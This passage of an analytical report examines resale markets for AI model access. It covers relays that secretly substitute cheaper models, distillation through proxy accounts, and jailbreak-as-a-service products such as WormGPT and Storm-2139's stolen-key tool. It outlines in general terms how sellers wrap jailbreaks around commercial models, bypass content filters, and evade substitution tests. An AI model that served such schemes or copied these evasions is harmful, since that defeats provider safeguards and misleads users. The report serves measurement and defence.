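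The researchers also tested safety by sending harmful requests, disguised with four published jailbreak methods, and having another model score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. Scores through the relays were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than through the official services. With one method, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the relays. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official service and 0.04 through relay A, but both scores are too low for the difference to mean much. The Gemini gap matters more because a researcher who tested the model through one of these relays would conclude that it was safer than it is.

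Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is only probabilistic evidence of which model answered, and that it does not show the operator meant to deceive anyone. Passing the tests does not prove that a model is genuine, since a close enough imitation could also pass. They do not extend their findings on substitution to the other 14 services, and even the three they tested may have changed suppliers since December 2025.

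Nobody can now establish which model produced the results in the 187 papers. The researchers have been notifying the papers' authors, and they recommend that anyone who uses a relay disclose its address and test it throughout the project. They kept the papers anonymous, partly because no norm required such checks when most of the authors did the work.

### Why cheating pays, and what restrains it

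In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was the used car market, where a bad car is called a "lemon". Buyers offer a price based on average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they withdraw, average quality falls, and buyers offer even less. Zhang and colleagues see the same problem in the relay market.

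Suppose a package of Claude tokens is worth $20 to a programmer, and a cheap substitute is worth $4. An honest relay pays $13 to supply the package and a dishonest one pays $2 (all four figures are invented). If a share h of sellers is honest, the most the programmer should pay is

20h + 4(1 − h)

This reaches $13 when h is about 56 percent. If a smaller share of sellers is honest, the honest ones lose money and leave. If a larger share is honest, they can stay in business, but each could make another $11 per package by cheating.

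A high price doesn't help buyers identify the faithful relays. Relay E charged about 28 percent less than the official price for GPT and Gemini models and had the fewest fingerprint failures, while H charged 9 percent more and failed on half its models. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints, and conclude that this refutes the claim that expensive relays are more faithful. Three sellers are too few to refute that claim, but buyers have no evidence for it either.

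Relays can also cheat customers by inflating their bills. Providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, which matters for coding tools because they repeatedly send the same project files. When a relay moves a customer to another account, the customer loses this discount and pays the full rate for the whole context. Qian notes that outsiders cannot easily tell whether an operator does this to keep accounts working or to sell more tokens.

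Some sellers tell customers what they are getting. Relay E draws on more than 54 suppliers and labels some of its products as reverse-engineered, distilled, degraded or unstable, and presumably charges less for them. The researchers bought eight products from E, all labelled as official, and two failed. Buying only official products may be one reason E did better than the other relays.

Some websites now test relays for substituted models, and some relays display badges showing that they passed. A single check is weak evidence, because the operator can change models the next day. An operator who recognises the test questions could also send only those to the genuine model. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend mixing test questions into normal use, either daily or every few thousand requests. The community lists that Qian describes rank relays by price and uptime, so a relay that substitutes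 models could still rank highly.

Reputation probably gives relays that want regular customers a stronger reason to be honest, since customers can spend a few yuan to test the answers and leave if they are bad. Chinese developers use the word *jiangzhi* ("dumbed down") for answers that seem too weak for the model they paid for. But customers mostly notice this on difficult tasks, and an anonymous operator with a bad reputation can reopen under a new name.

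Cheating has not made the market collapse, as it would in the extreme version of Akerlof's argument. Stolen keys and split subscriptions can make the real model so cheap to supply that an honest relay survives at a low price, and many customers can tolerate an occasional bad answer. Cheating seems more likely to keep out buyers who need to know exactly what they are using, such as a hospital or a careful researcher. Nobody appears to have measured how many customers it drives away.

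### Coding sessions as training data

A relay operator can store every prompt and answer. When a customer uses a coding tool, the log can include the project's existing code, the programmer's instructions, the model's attempts, the error messages and a final working version. Companies that train models want these logs because they pair a real engineering problem with a solution that somebody has checked. They can use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good examples. If the logs also contain the stronger model's reasoning, they can train their own model to imitate it. Hiring engineers to produce the same examples would be expensive, but a relay's customers produce them while paying for the service.

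Several Chinese developers have said that relays use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian reports this but calls systematic harvesting and sale "unverified". Later in the article she writes that users' data "demonstrably" enters markets for model training, data brokerage and fraud, which goes further than her evidence. She did find several datasets with no clear source that contained Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They could have come from a relay or from somebody's own account.

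Operators can read and keep the logs, and there is good reason to think the logs are worth money. But the claim that relays routinely sell them rests on what people in the trade say. Buyers would also have trouble judging the quality of the logs, because a relay that secretly answers with a cheaper model ends up with logs of the cheaper model.

Operators who can read a request can also alter the answer. This is more dangerous with a coding tool than with a chatbot, because the tool may edit files and run commands before anyone reads what the model wrote. Project files can also contain passwords and API keys, which the operator can copy. The fingerprinting in the CISPA audit is not designed to detect silent changes to a prompt, and an operator who tampered with one answer in several thousand would probably pass every test in the audit. Some developers also warn that operators could use leaked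 data for fraud or blackmail, although Qian describes no actual case.

### Distillation through proxy accounts

Companies that want to train on an American model's answers can also buy relay access. In February 2026, Anthropic blamed Chinese distillers for 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted examples of coding and tool use. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer.

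Anthropic said the companies used commercial services that resell access. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made them harder to detect. A single distillation prompt can look harmless, so Anthropic looked for tens of thousands of variations across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It linked the campaigns to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in Moonshot's case, the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the records. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

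Anthropic's post is closer to Qian's view of the relay market than her criticism of the post suggests, because it describes commercial resellers with customers besides those distilling models. Ordinary programmers may have used many of the same fraudulent accounts, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of how much distillation took place.

Other American companies made similar complaints that month. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models through "new, obfuscated methods". Lawfare mentions a case at Google involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

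In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models (quoted in ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). The memo did not name any companies. By July, a White House official had accused Moonshot of covertly using Fable to build its Kimi K3 model, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026).

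On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI said that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Besides relays, the companies had allegedly used cloud providers, premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers, and third-party aggregators that automatically obscure details about the user.

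Some details in the advisory cannot be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and the first version of GPT-5 came out that August. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later update to V3, but the agencies do not say so. For Moonshot, they list GPT-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. These errors do not disprove the broader accusation, but they are a reason to want more evidence than the advisory provides.

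The agencies also advised American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the data is less useful for training. Anthropic had said in February that it was developing safeguards with a similar purpose. A programmer whose requests go through the same accounts as a distiller's could then get worse answers from the genuine model. The programmer would probably blame the relay, and future auditors might too.

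### The Chinese replies and the dispute over how much distillation explains

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that when China's commerce ministry defended distillation the day after the advisory, it also called the American accusations groundless and without legal basis. Writing in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, add that the ministry accused the United States of a double standard. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li also point out that the advisory contained no evidence for its accusations.

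Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the American reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). An earlier commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the April memo as a sign of American unease about Chinese AI, particularly its open-source models.

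These replies mostly defend distillation as a technique, which the American agencies and Anthropic also accept as legitimate. They do not address the accusation that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to get the data. Chinese officials came closer to addressing it in private talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

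That account comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that Beijing encourages it to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The government documents contain no instruction to companies to distil American models.

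Distillation sometimes needs only thousands of exchanges. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, expanded them to 10,750 examples with translations, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it in training. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

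Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. The US official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a position between these, saying the progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It also argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and it has long supported export controls on them.

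The documents Reuters reviewed show that distillation is common, but not how much it improved the leading Chinese models. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a stronger model can do, and a company still needs computing power and a capable model of its own to train. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American data and compare the two. The Chinese companies could run this test, but they have little reason to publish the results.

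## Jailbreaks and unrestricted chatbots sold as a service

Most relay customers want an ordinary model at a lower price or in a country where they could not otherwise buy it. A smaller trade serves people who can already use a chatbot but want things it refuses to produce, such as phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), malicious code or sexual images of real people. Sellers on hacking forums and Telegram promise them a model that never refuses.

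The advertisements tend to sound alike, but there are four different products behind them:

- A wrapper around a commercial model. The seller adds a jailbreak to each request and passes it to a model such as GPT or Gemini. The product fails if the provider fixes the weakness or closes the seller's accounts.
- An open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, and its original developer cannot switch it off. The seller supplies the computer and the interface.
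- A tool bundled with stolen keys. The customer gets software for making prohibited content and somebody else's account to run it on.
- Nothing at all. The buyer usually pays in cryptocurrency and can hardly complain to the police.

Sellers can combine several of these, and their advertisements rarely reveal which ones are on offer. Researchers have to obtain and test the product to find out, and few have done so.

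### What the first study found

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of this trade, *Malla*. They searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023. They filtered these with GPT-4 and checked those that remained by hand, which left 25 listings from 11 sellers for 14 services.

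The study's headline count of 212 also includes 198 projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where people share chatbots. The researchers selected projects flagged by a classifier for explicit text, then kept those that gave a usable answer to a malicious request at least once in three tries. A sexual role-play bot with weak safeguards could therefore count. The FlowGPT projects averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary projects. This suggests a lot of interest in unrestricted chatbots, but not necessarily in cybercrime.

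The researchers obtained nine of the 14 commercial services, two as free samples and seven by buying them. Another seller grew suspicious and refused to deal with them. Three of their ten paid orders, including one for the well-known WormGPT, were apparently fraudulent, as the sellers took the money and sent nothing. Other buyers complained on forums about the same thing.

Five of the nine services had stopped working by March 2024:

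| Service | Price | Model behind it | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| WolfGPT | $150, paid once | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | OpenAI retired the model |
| Evil-GPT | $10, paid once | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | OpenAI retired the model |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003, according to its own interface | OpenAI retired the model |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | its website shut down |
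| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | possibly GPT-3.5 | its website shut down |

Of the four that survived, two were jailbreak prompts sold for a forum's own currency, one was a wrapper around GPT-3.5, and one seems to have used a modified version of Meta's open Llama 2. So most of these "criminal" chatbots were OpenAI models under another name, and three of them disappeared when OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024. But 24 of the 25 listings were still online, so counting advertisements would have made the market look much healthier than it was.

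Monthly subscriptions cost between $65 and $199. Lin and colleagues suggest that services based on jailbreak prompts were cheaper than those with specially trained models. But they classed WormGPT as a specially trained model without ever getting access to it, and the surviving GPT-3.5 wrapper was not especially cheap at $90 a month.

### What WormGPT earned

The researchers also found two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used for payments. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, these received $28,325, or roughly $16,000 a month. These payments are much better evidence of revenue than a seller's claims, but the total would leave out payments to any other address, and some of the money came from people who never got the product.

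WormGPT's number of customers is hard to work out. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025) gives its prices as €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year. If everyone had paid €60 a month (about $66 at the time), the $28,325 in payments would have bought about 430 months of access. But the 27 Bitcoin payments averaged $992 and the 57 Ethereum payments averaged $27, and neither average fits those prices. Lin and colleagues say they checked the amounts against WormGPT's prices, so they may have swapped the two transaction counts, or some transfers may have combined several orders.

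WormGPT announced that it was closing because of media attention, but Lin and colleagues found a WormGPT storefront still online in June 2024. It is unclear what a customer would have received from it.

### Newer products under old names

The original WormGPT was reportedly built on GPT-J, a small open model, and other sellers later reused the name. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* describes two later versions, advertised in October 2024 and February 2025, which customers used by subscribing to a Telegram chatbot. Researchers at the network security company Cato Networks tested both. One ran on Grok, xAI's commercial model, and the other on Mixtral, whose weights Mistral AI has released. Neither seller appears to have developed a model. According to CyberScoop, people usually assemble such products from existing open-source models and other tools.

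Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) was mainly about attackers who had started to use AI inside their malware. The group also judged that the underground market for AI tools had "matured in 2025", because sellers now offered products that covered several stages of an attack. That judgement is based on what was on sale, so it does not show how well the products worked or how many people bought them.

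The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* had firmer evidence about one toolkit, which its seller advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI that could write malware and run phishing campaigns while keeping the customer's activity private. Google found that it was actually a collection of open-source programs connected to several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Google could confirm this because some of the customers' requests reached its own servers, and it shut down the accounts and projects that it linked to the toolkit.

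Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on established ones. It also saw an advertisement for a tool that supposedly created autonomous agents, but found no sign that anyone was using it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that attackers were seeking anonymous, premium access to mainstream models through relay software and automated sign-ups, with free trials covering part of the cost. Ordinary resellers get their access the same way. A criminal who knows how to jailbreak a model needs only access to it, and can get that from a relay that also serves students and programmers. Theft also connects the two trades, since Google's February report says that attackers regularly steal API keys from badly secured relays.

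### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented seller of the third product, a tool bundled with stolen keys, is a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) sets out the allegations. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited content on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft does not know how the group got all of the keys, but says the group collected some from public sources.

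According to the complaint, the group offered an image-making program with a simple interface and a relay that used the stolen keys to connect it to Azure. Users did not need to write code or have their own Azure account. Microsoft alleges that the software also helped users bypass its content filters, and that users produced thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

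Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users. At least three of the people Microsoft sued as users did not fit its description of the business well, because they had used the stolen access but did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. They may just have wanted free or cheap image generation.

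Microsoft filed a civil suit in the Eastern District of Virginia on 19 December 2024 against ten people it could not yet name. It sued under laws against computer intrusion, racketeering, trademark abuse and the circumvention of copyright protection, and made two claims under Virginia law. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation, and the order became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*.

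On channels that Microsoft was monitoring, members of the group quickly began speculating about who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users, but its sender was trying to get someone else into trouble and may have exaggerated.

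On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but The Record reported that Microsoft withheld their names. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois so that the lawsuit would not interfere with a possible criminal case, but kept the right to refile the claims. It said it was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and other countries.

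No arrest, conviction or final judgment appears to have become public since then. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases through June 2026, says the seizure cut off the group's revenue but mentions no legal outcome for any member. For other cases, it reports that an Egyptian court sentenced members of one phishing business to two to three years in prison and that police in Nigeria made arrests linked to another.

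Microsoft saw the group's reaction as evidence of a "powerful deterrent impact". The messages suggest that members were frightened and no longer trusted one another, which matters in a business that depends on people sharing stolen keys. But Microsoft published no figures on use of the tools before and after the seizure. Other relays were still selling stolen access in early 2025, so customers who lost this one had alternatives. An American court is also very unlikely to collect damages from a defendant in Iran.

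### A small market beside ordinary resale

The available measures suggest that this trade is much smaller than the resale of ordinary model access. Lin and colleagues found 25 listings in 2023. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of open models without safeguards, searched three hacking forums and found 32 relevant listings among 16,106 results. Only 20 of the 32 promoted an application. By comparison, Team Cymru counted more than 80,000 relay servers, and estimates of the number of people reselling Claude in China start in the thousands.

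The difference in income is harder to measure, but the $16,000 a month that WormGPT made at the height of its fame was not large by the standards of resale. A reseller would make as much from twenty fully used $200 Claude plans, resold at 10 percent of the list price, and would attract much less attention from the police.

Both forum studies will have missed private groups, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* did not look for wrappers around commercial models. Both also leave out people who get unrestricted content from an ordinary relay. The prompts Sysdig saw on stolen accounts were mostly role-play, much of it sexual. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* also lists erotic role-play among the uses that sellers advertise, along with hacking and malicious code. No one seems to have counted everyone who pays for a chatbot with fewer restrictions, but that count would be much larger than one limited to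 criminals.

### Why people pay when open models are free

Open models that do not refuse requests are free to download, but some people who pay $100 a month for one probably don't know that. Others lack the hardware or skill to run one themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group says underground tools help attackers with little technical ability or money. Those attackers would also find it hardest to tell a specially trained model from a renamed one.

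Skilled attackers have less reason to buy these services. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that groups linked to China and North Korea have tried to jailbreak Gemini themselves. One Chinese group used Gemini several days a week and still failed to get the prohibited capabilities it asked for, but such a group would probably gain little from subscribing to someone else's chatbot.

Free models also create competition from people who are not selling anything. The 12 listings in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that did not promote an application came from users explaining how to build one at home, for readers who wanted an alternative to commercial services. This should limit what a seller of an open model can charge to roughly what buyers would pay to avoid setting it up themselves.

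Sellers can still charge more for commercial models if those models are better at the task, and they seem to prefer them. Most of the services that Lin and colleagues examined in 2023 used OpenAI's models, and Google found a seller using Gemini more than two years later. Quality is one possible reason, and cost is another. An open model is free, but someone has to pay for the computer that runs it. A seller with stolen keys can leave the bill for GPT or Gemini to the keys' owners, so a commercial model may be cheaper to offer.

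If so, better protection of keys and accounts would push sellers towards open models and raise their costs, but would not remove the product. Providers can close accounts and fix weaknesses in their own models, but Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that nothing directly prevents criminals from developing their own AI tools. The harm prevented by this shift would depend on how far open models lag behind at the particular task, and writing a phishing email does not require the best model.

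### Whether gated models create a premium

Gated releases could revive demand at the top of the market. Anthropic charges the same for Claude Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, the more heavily safeguarded version of the same model. If someone paid more for illicit access to Mythos than to Fable, the difference would be close to a market price for avoiding Fable's additional safeguards.

A jailbreak for Fable would compete with Mythos access, so neither could cost much more than the other unless it was more reliable. A Mythos account should be more reliable, because Anthropic could fix the weakness behind a jailbreak at any time. But the account would also be riskier to sell. The seller would have to pass the verification programme by fraud, misuse an employer's account or steal a key from an approved organisation, and Anthropic keeps records of how customers use Mythos. In the account model, the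 set-up cost A is high and the ban rate b probably is too. Theft avoids most of the set-up cost, so stolen keys seem a more likely source than farmed accounts.

This premium is still a prediction, and advertisements offering Mythos would be poor evidence for it because a dishonest seller could supply Fable instead. The two models would give much the same answers to most requests. The buyer would notice if Fable refused outright, but its safeguards sometimes weaken an answer instead of blocking it, and a buyer who needs the model's help with the task may not be able to tell that something is missing.

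## What bans, identity checks and lawsuits have done to model resale

AI companies respond to resale mainly by closing accounts. They have also tightened identity checks, and Microsoft has sued one group of sellers, Storm-2139. Relays are still easy to find, but this does not prove that the controls have failed, because they may have made the trade smaller or more expensive.

### What would count as success

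A successful control should raise the price of genuine access, reduce the amount of resale, make the service worse or reduce harmful use. Each of these can also change for unrelated reasons:

| Measure | Change that would suggest success | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of genuine access, as a share of the list price | it rises | a popular new model has increased demand |
| Number of relays and their traffic | they fall | sellers have moved to private groups where researchers cannot count them |
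| Quality of service | outages and failed requests become more common | the operator is incompetent or is saving money |
| Harmful use through resold accounts | it falls | users have become better at hiding it |

Different measures of resale can also give conflicting results. If half of all relays closed and the rest took over their customers, there would be fewer sellers but just as much resale. If the remaining relays answered more requests with a cheap substitute model, the advertised price could stay the same while access to the genuine model became scarcer.

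Which measure matters most depends on the purpose of the control. Anthropic's reasons for excluding Chinese-owned companies included military use and distillation. A control that drove away thousands of students but left one large distiller with a reliable supply would do little to address those concerns. A provider mainly worried about stolen cards could reasonably be satisfied if every relay started paying full price.

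The number of accounts banned is the easiest figure for a provider to publish, but it doesn't show how many working accounts resellers still have. Daily bans equal that number multiplied by the share of accounts the provider closes each day. Suppose resellers hold 10,000 accounts and the provider bans 5 percent a day, or 500. If it doubles the ban rate and resellers replace every account they lose, it bans 1,000 a day, but customers still have 10,000 accounts to draw on. The extra cost of replacing accounts may eventually push most resellers out. If only 1,000 accounts are left, the provider bans 100 a day, fewer than at the start even though the control has worked.

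Every account also has equal weight in the count. A free account that the provider closed before anyone used it counts as much as a corporate account that served a whole office. So does an honest customer's account that the provider closed by mistake.

### Resale since the April 2026 identity checks

Resellers still offered cheap access after Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. In May, Qian reported that customers could buy Claude tokens for as little as 10 percent of the official price, and Lenhard's price list from June included ten relays that typically charged no more than 6 percent.

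It is harder to say whether the identity checks raised prices at all. Anthropic applies the checks selectively, so many pooled accounts may never have faced one, and relays could have been using accounts opened before April. No comparable prices exist from before the checks. A relay that lost its Claude accounts might also have kept its price and switched its customers to a cheaper model.

Qian estimates that a replacement relay takes only hours to set up, but she gives no timed example. The software is easy to get because it is free, but finding accounts that have already passed an identity check may take longer, and an operator who reopens under a new name has to win back the old customers. Some businesses promise to replace a banned account within a day. The price they charge for that promise should rise with the ban rate, which would make it a useful measure, but nobody seems to have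 collected these prices.

The best count of closures comes from Zhang and colleagues. Of the 17 services they studied, two shut down during the measurements and another two had closed by the time they wrote the paper. They link this instability to the operators' lack of transparency. An operator could have lost its accounts to a ban, but it could also have run out of money or moved to a new address. Nobody has established how often such small businesses close without enforcement, so the four closures are weak evidence about its effect.

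### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 as part of its application to sell shares to the public, discloses how much of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules. The company has good reason to be careful, because investors can sue over false statements in such a filing. However, this version is preliminary, and the company may still change it.

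Customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September and expects that share to fall, but it warned that some customers could return through replacement accounts.

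The estimate covers much more than resale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that it includes customers who breached either the usage policies or the commercial terms. A customer who used Claude for a prohibited purpose under their own name would therefore count.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how much resellers use. A reseller can get $8,000 worth of tokens from a $200 Anthropic plan. An account that runs on free credit brings in no revenue, while a shell company that pays the full API price brings in revenue for all the tokens it uses. Resellers' share of the tokens could easily be larger than their share of the revenue.

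If Anthropic updates the estimate, the change will be hard to interpret. A lower figure could mean that violators had left or that they had become harder to detect. Anthropic acknowledges that better monitoring may uncover activity it had missed, which would raise the figure. Total revenue will not show what happened either, because new model prices and contractual discounts alone reduced it by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

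Enforcement can also cost the provider money. Anthropic earns revenue from rule-breaking customers until it cuts them off, and it warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. It probably gains by quickly closing accounts opened with stolen cards or shared among many users, but a reseller who pays the full API price through a foreign company is profitable.

The threat of regulatory action gives AI companies a reason to enforce their access controls. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises Anthropic's warning that it could face such action if it fails, or appears to fail, to keep foreign state actors away from its models. Anthropic also disclosed that its measures for complying with export rules had not always worked and that third parties had circumvented its controls. The disclosure does not show how widespread the circumvention was.

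### How a study could measure the effect

No published study appears to compare resale prices before and after a provider introduced a control. Researchers would need to start collecting prices before the change, and they would need a similar product that the change did not affect. If Anthropic tightened its checks and OpenAI did not, they could use GPT access for comparison:

effect = (C₂ − C₁) − (G₂ − G₁)

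C and G are the resale prices of Claude and GPT, each as a percentage of its list price, and 1 and 2 mean before and after. In an invented example, Claude access rises from 10 to 16 percent of the list price and GPT access rises from 10 to 12 percent, so the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. Subtracting the change in GPT prices removes whatever affected both products, such as a general rise in demand.

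This would probably underestimate the effect, because some customers would switch to GPT when Claude access became expensive, which would raise the price of GPT too. Researchers would also have to check that each relay was supplying the model it advertised. Relays decide how many tokens to bill for, so it would be safer to run the same tasks every week and record how much each relay deducted. Relays that closed would have to stay in the data, because the surviving ones alone would make the market look healthier than it was.

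Lenhard's tracking of 49 relays could provide part of the baseline for measuring the effect of the next change. Anthropic could measure that effect more accurately because it knows how long each account lasted. It could apply a stricter check to a random half of new accounts and compare how many from each half later appeared in relay traffic.

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 made it unusually easy to test whether relays served the model they advertised. Any relay that claimed to answer with Fable 5 during those weeks must have used something else. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

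### Four studies of older markets

Researchers have measured enforcement more carefully in other online markets, of which the trade in fake Twitter accounts is probably the closest parallel. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues spent ten months buying more than 120,000 accounts from 27 sellers, at a median price of about 4 cents each. They used patterns in how the sellers named and registered these accounts to find several million more, and Twitter disabled 95 percent of them. When the researchers then placed new orders with the largest sellers, about 90 percent of the accounts they received were already suspended. Among accounts bought two weeks later, the share was 54 percent.

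If sellers kept charging 4 cents per account, a working account cost about 40 cents just after the mass suspension (4 ÷ 0.10) and about 9 cents two weeks later (4 ÷ 0.46). That was still roughly twice the cost before the suspension, but most of the increase had disappeared. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues concluded that lasting disruption would require making registration more expensive and catching fake accounts at sign-up.

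Google had tried to make registration more expensive by requiring a phone number. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 4,695 verified Google accounts over ten months and examined a random sample of 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. Account prices fell by 30 to 40 percent as sellers turned to free internet phone services and short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. Prices stayed down until Google penalised the phone companies whose numbers sellers abused most. The timing does not prove the cause, but it suggests that the cost of passing an identity check depends on the cheapest credential it accepts, and can fall even if the rule stays the same.

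Other companies have tried to stop sellers from getting paid. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed sellers of counterfeit medicines and software for two years. The researchers made test purchases to identify the bank that handled each seller's card payments, and compared the results with brand owners' complaints to the card networks. A complaint could lead a bank to drop the seller. Sellers could replace a website in minutes, but few banks would take their business. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95 percent of the spam-advertised medicines, replicas and software it covered. Pressure worked best when brand owners kept making purchases and complaints. Sellers responded partly by refusing orders that looked like test purchases.

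In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues studied websites that charge a few tens of dollars a month to flood a target with internet traffic until it stops responding. They had five years of data on the attacks, so they could measure the harm directly instead of counting sellers. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single site reduced attacks only briefly. When a forum closed the section where these services advertised, attacks fell for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI made arrests and seized 15 sites, and attacks dropped by a third for at least ten weeks.

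### What carries over to sellers in China

Twitter and Google relied on their own data and sign-up rules, so an AI provider can do the same wherever the sellers live. But Twitter's sellers kept large stocks of unused accounts, which made a sudden mass suspension expensive for them. A relay uses its accounts as soon as it gets them, so it has fewer unused accounts to lose.

Rejecting weak credentials is also harder when the credential is a real person's passport. Google could penalise an internet phone service without losing many honest users. But if an AI company rejected passports from every country where agents recruit people to pass its checks, it would also exclude all its honest customers there.

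Pressure through payment companies is much less effective against relays than it was against sellers of counterfeit medicines. Those sellers' customers paid through international card networks, which could fine the sellers' banks. Relay customers mostly pay through WeChat or Alipay, where American companies have no such influence. Stablecoin issuers can often freeze a balance, but most of the services Chainalysis surveyed did not accept cryptocurrency, and many of the others could switch to ordinary payment apps.

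Looking at how a relay's suppliers pay the provider may be more effective. They often use foreign or virtual cards, whose issuers usually depend on international card networks. This approach would not affect accounts that run on stolen keys or free credit.

The FBI could seize websites and arrest operators in countries that cooperated with it. A relay operator who stays in Beijing is unlikely to be arrested on an American warrant. The operator's advertising is easier to disrupt. Feldman lists GitHub, which Microsoft owns, alongside Taobao and Telegram as places where resellers advertise openly. If GitHub removed its public lists of relays, new customers would have more trouble finding a seller, but they could still search Taobao.

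### The legal tools against resellers

Feldman says the resellers sell access illegally and argues that the US government has the tools to pursue them. Whether a particular resale breaks American law depends largely on how the seller obtained the access.

Contract law covers the most resellers, because almost every relay breaks a provider's terms. Suing is much harder than closing an account, since the provider has to identify the operator and then collect any damages from someone who may have no assets outside China.

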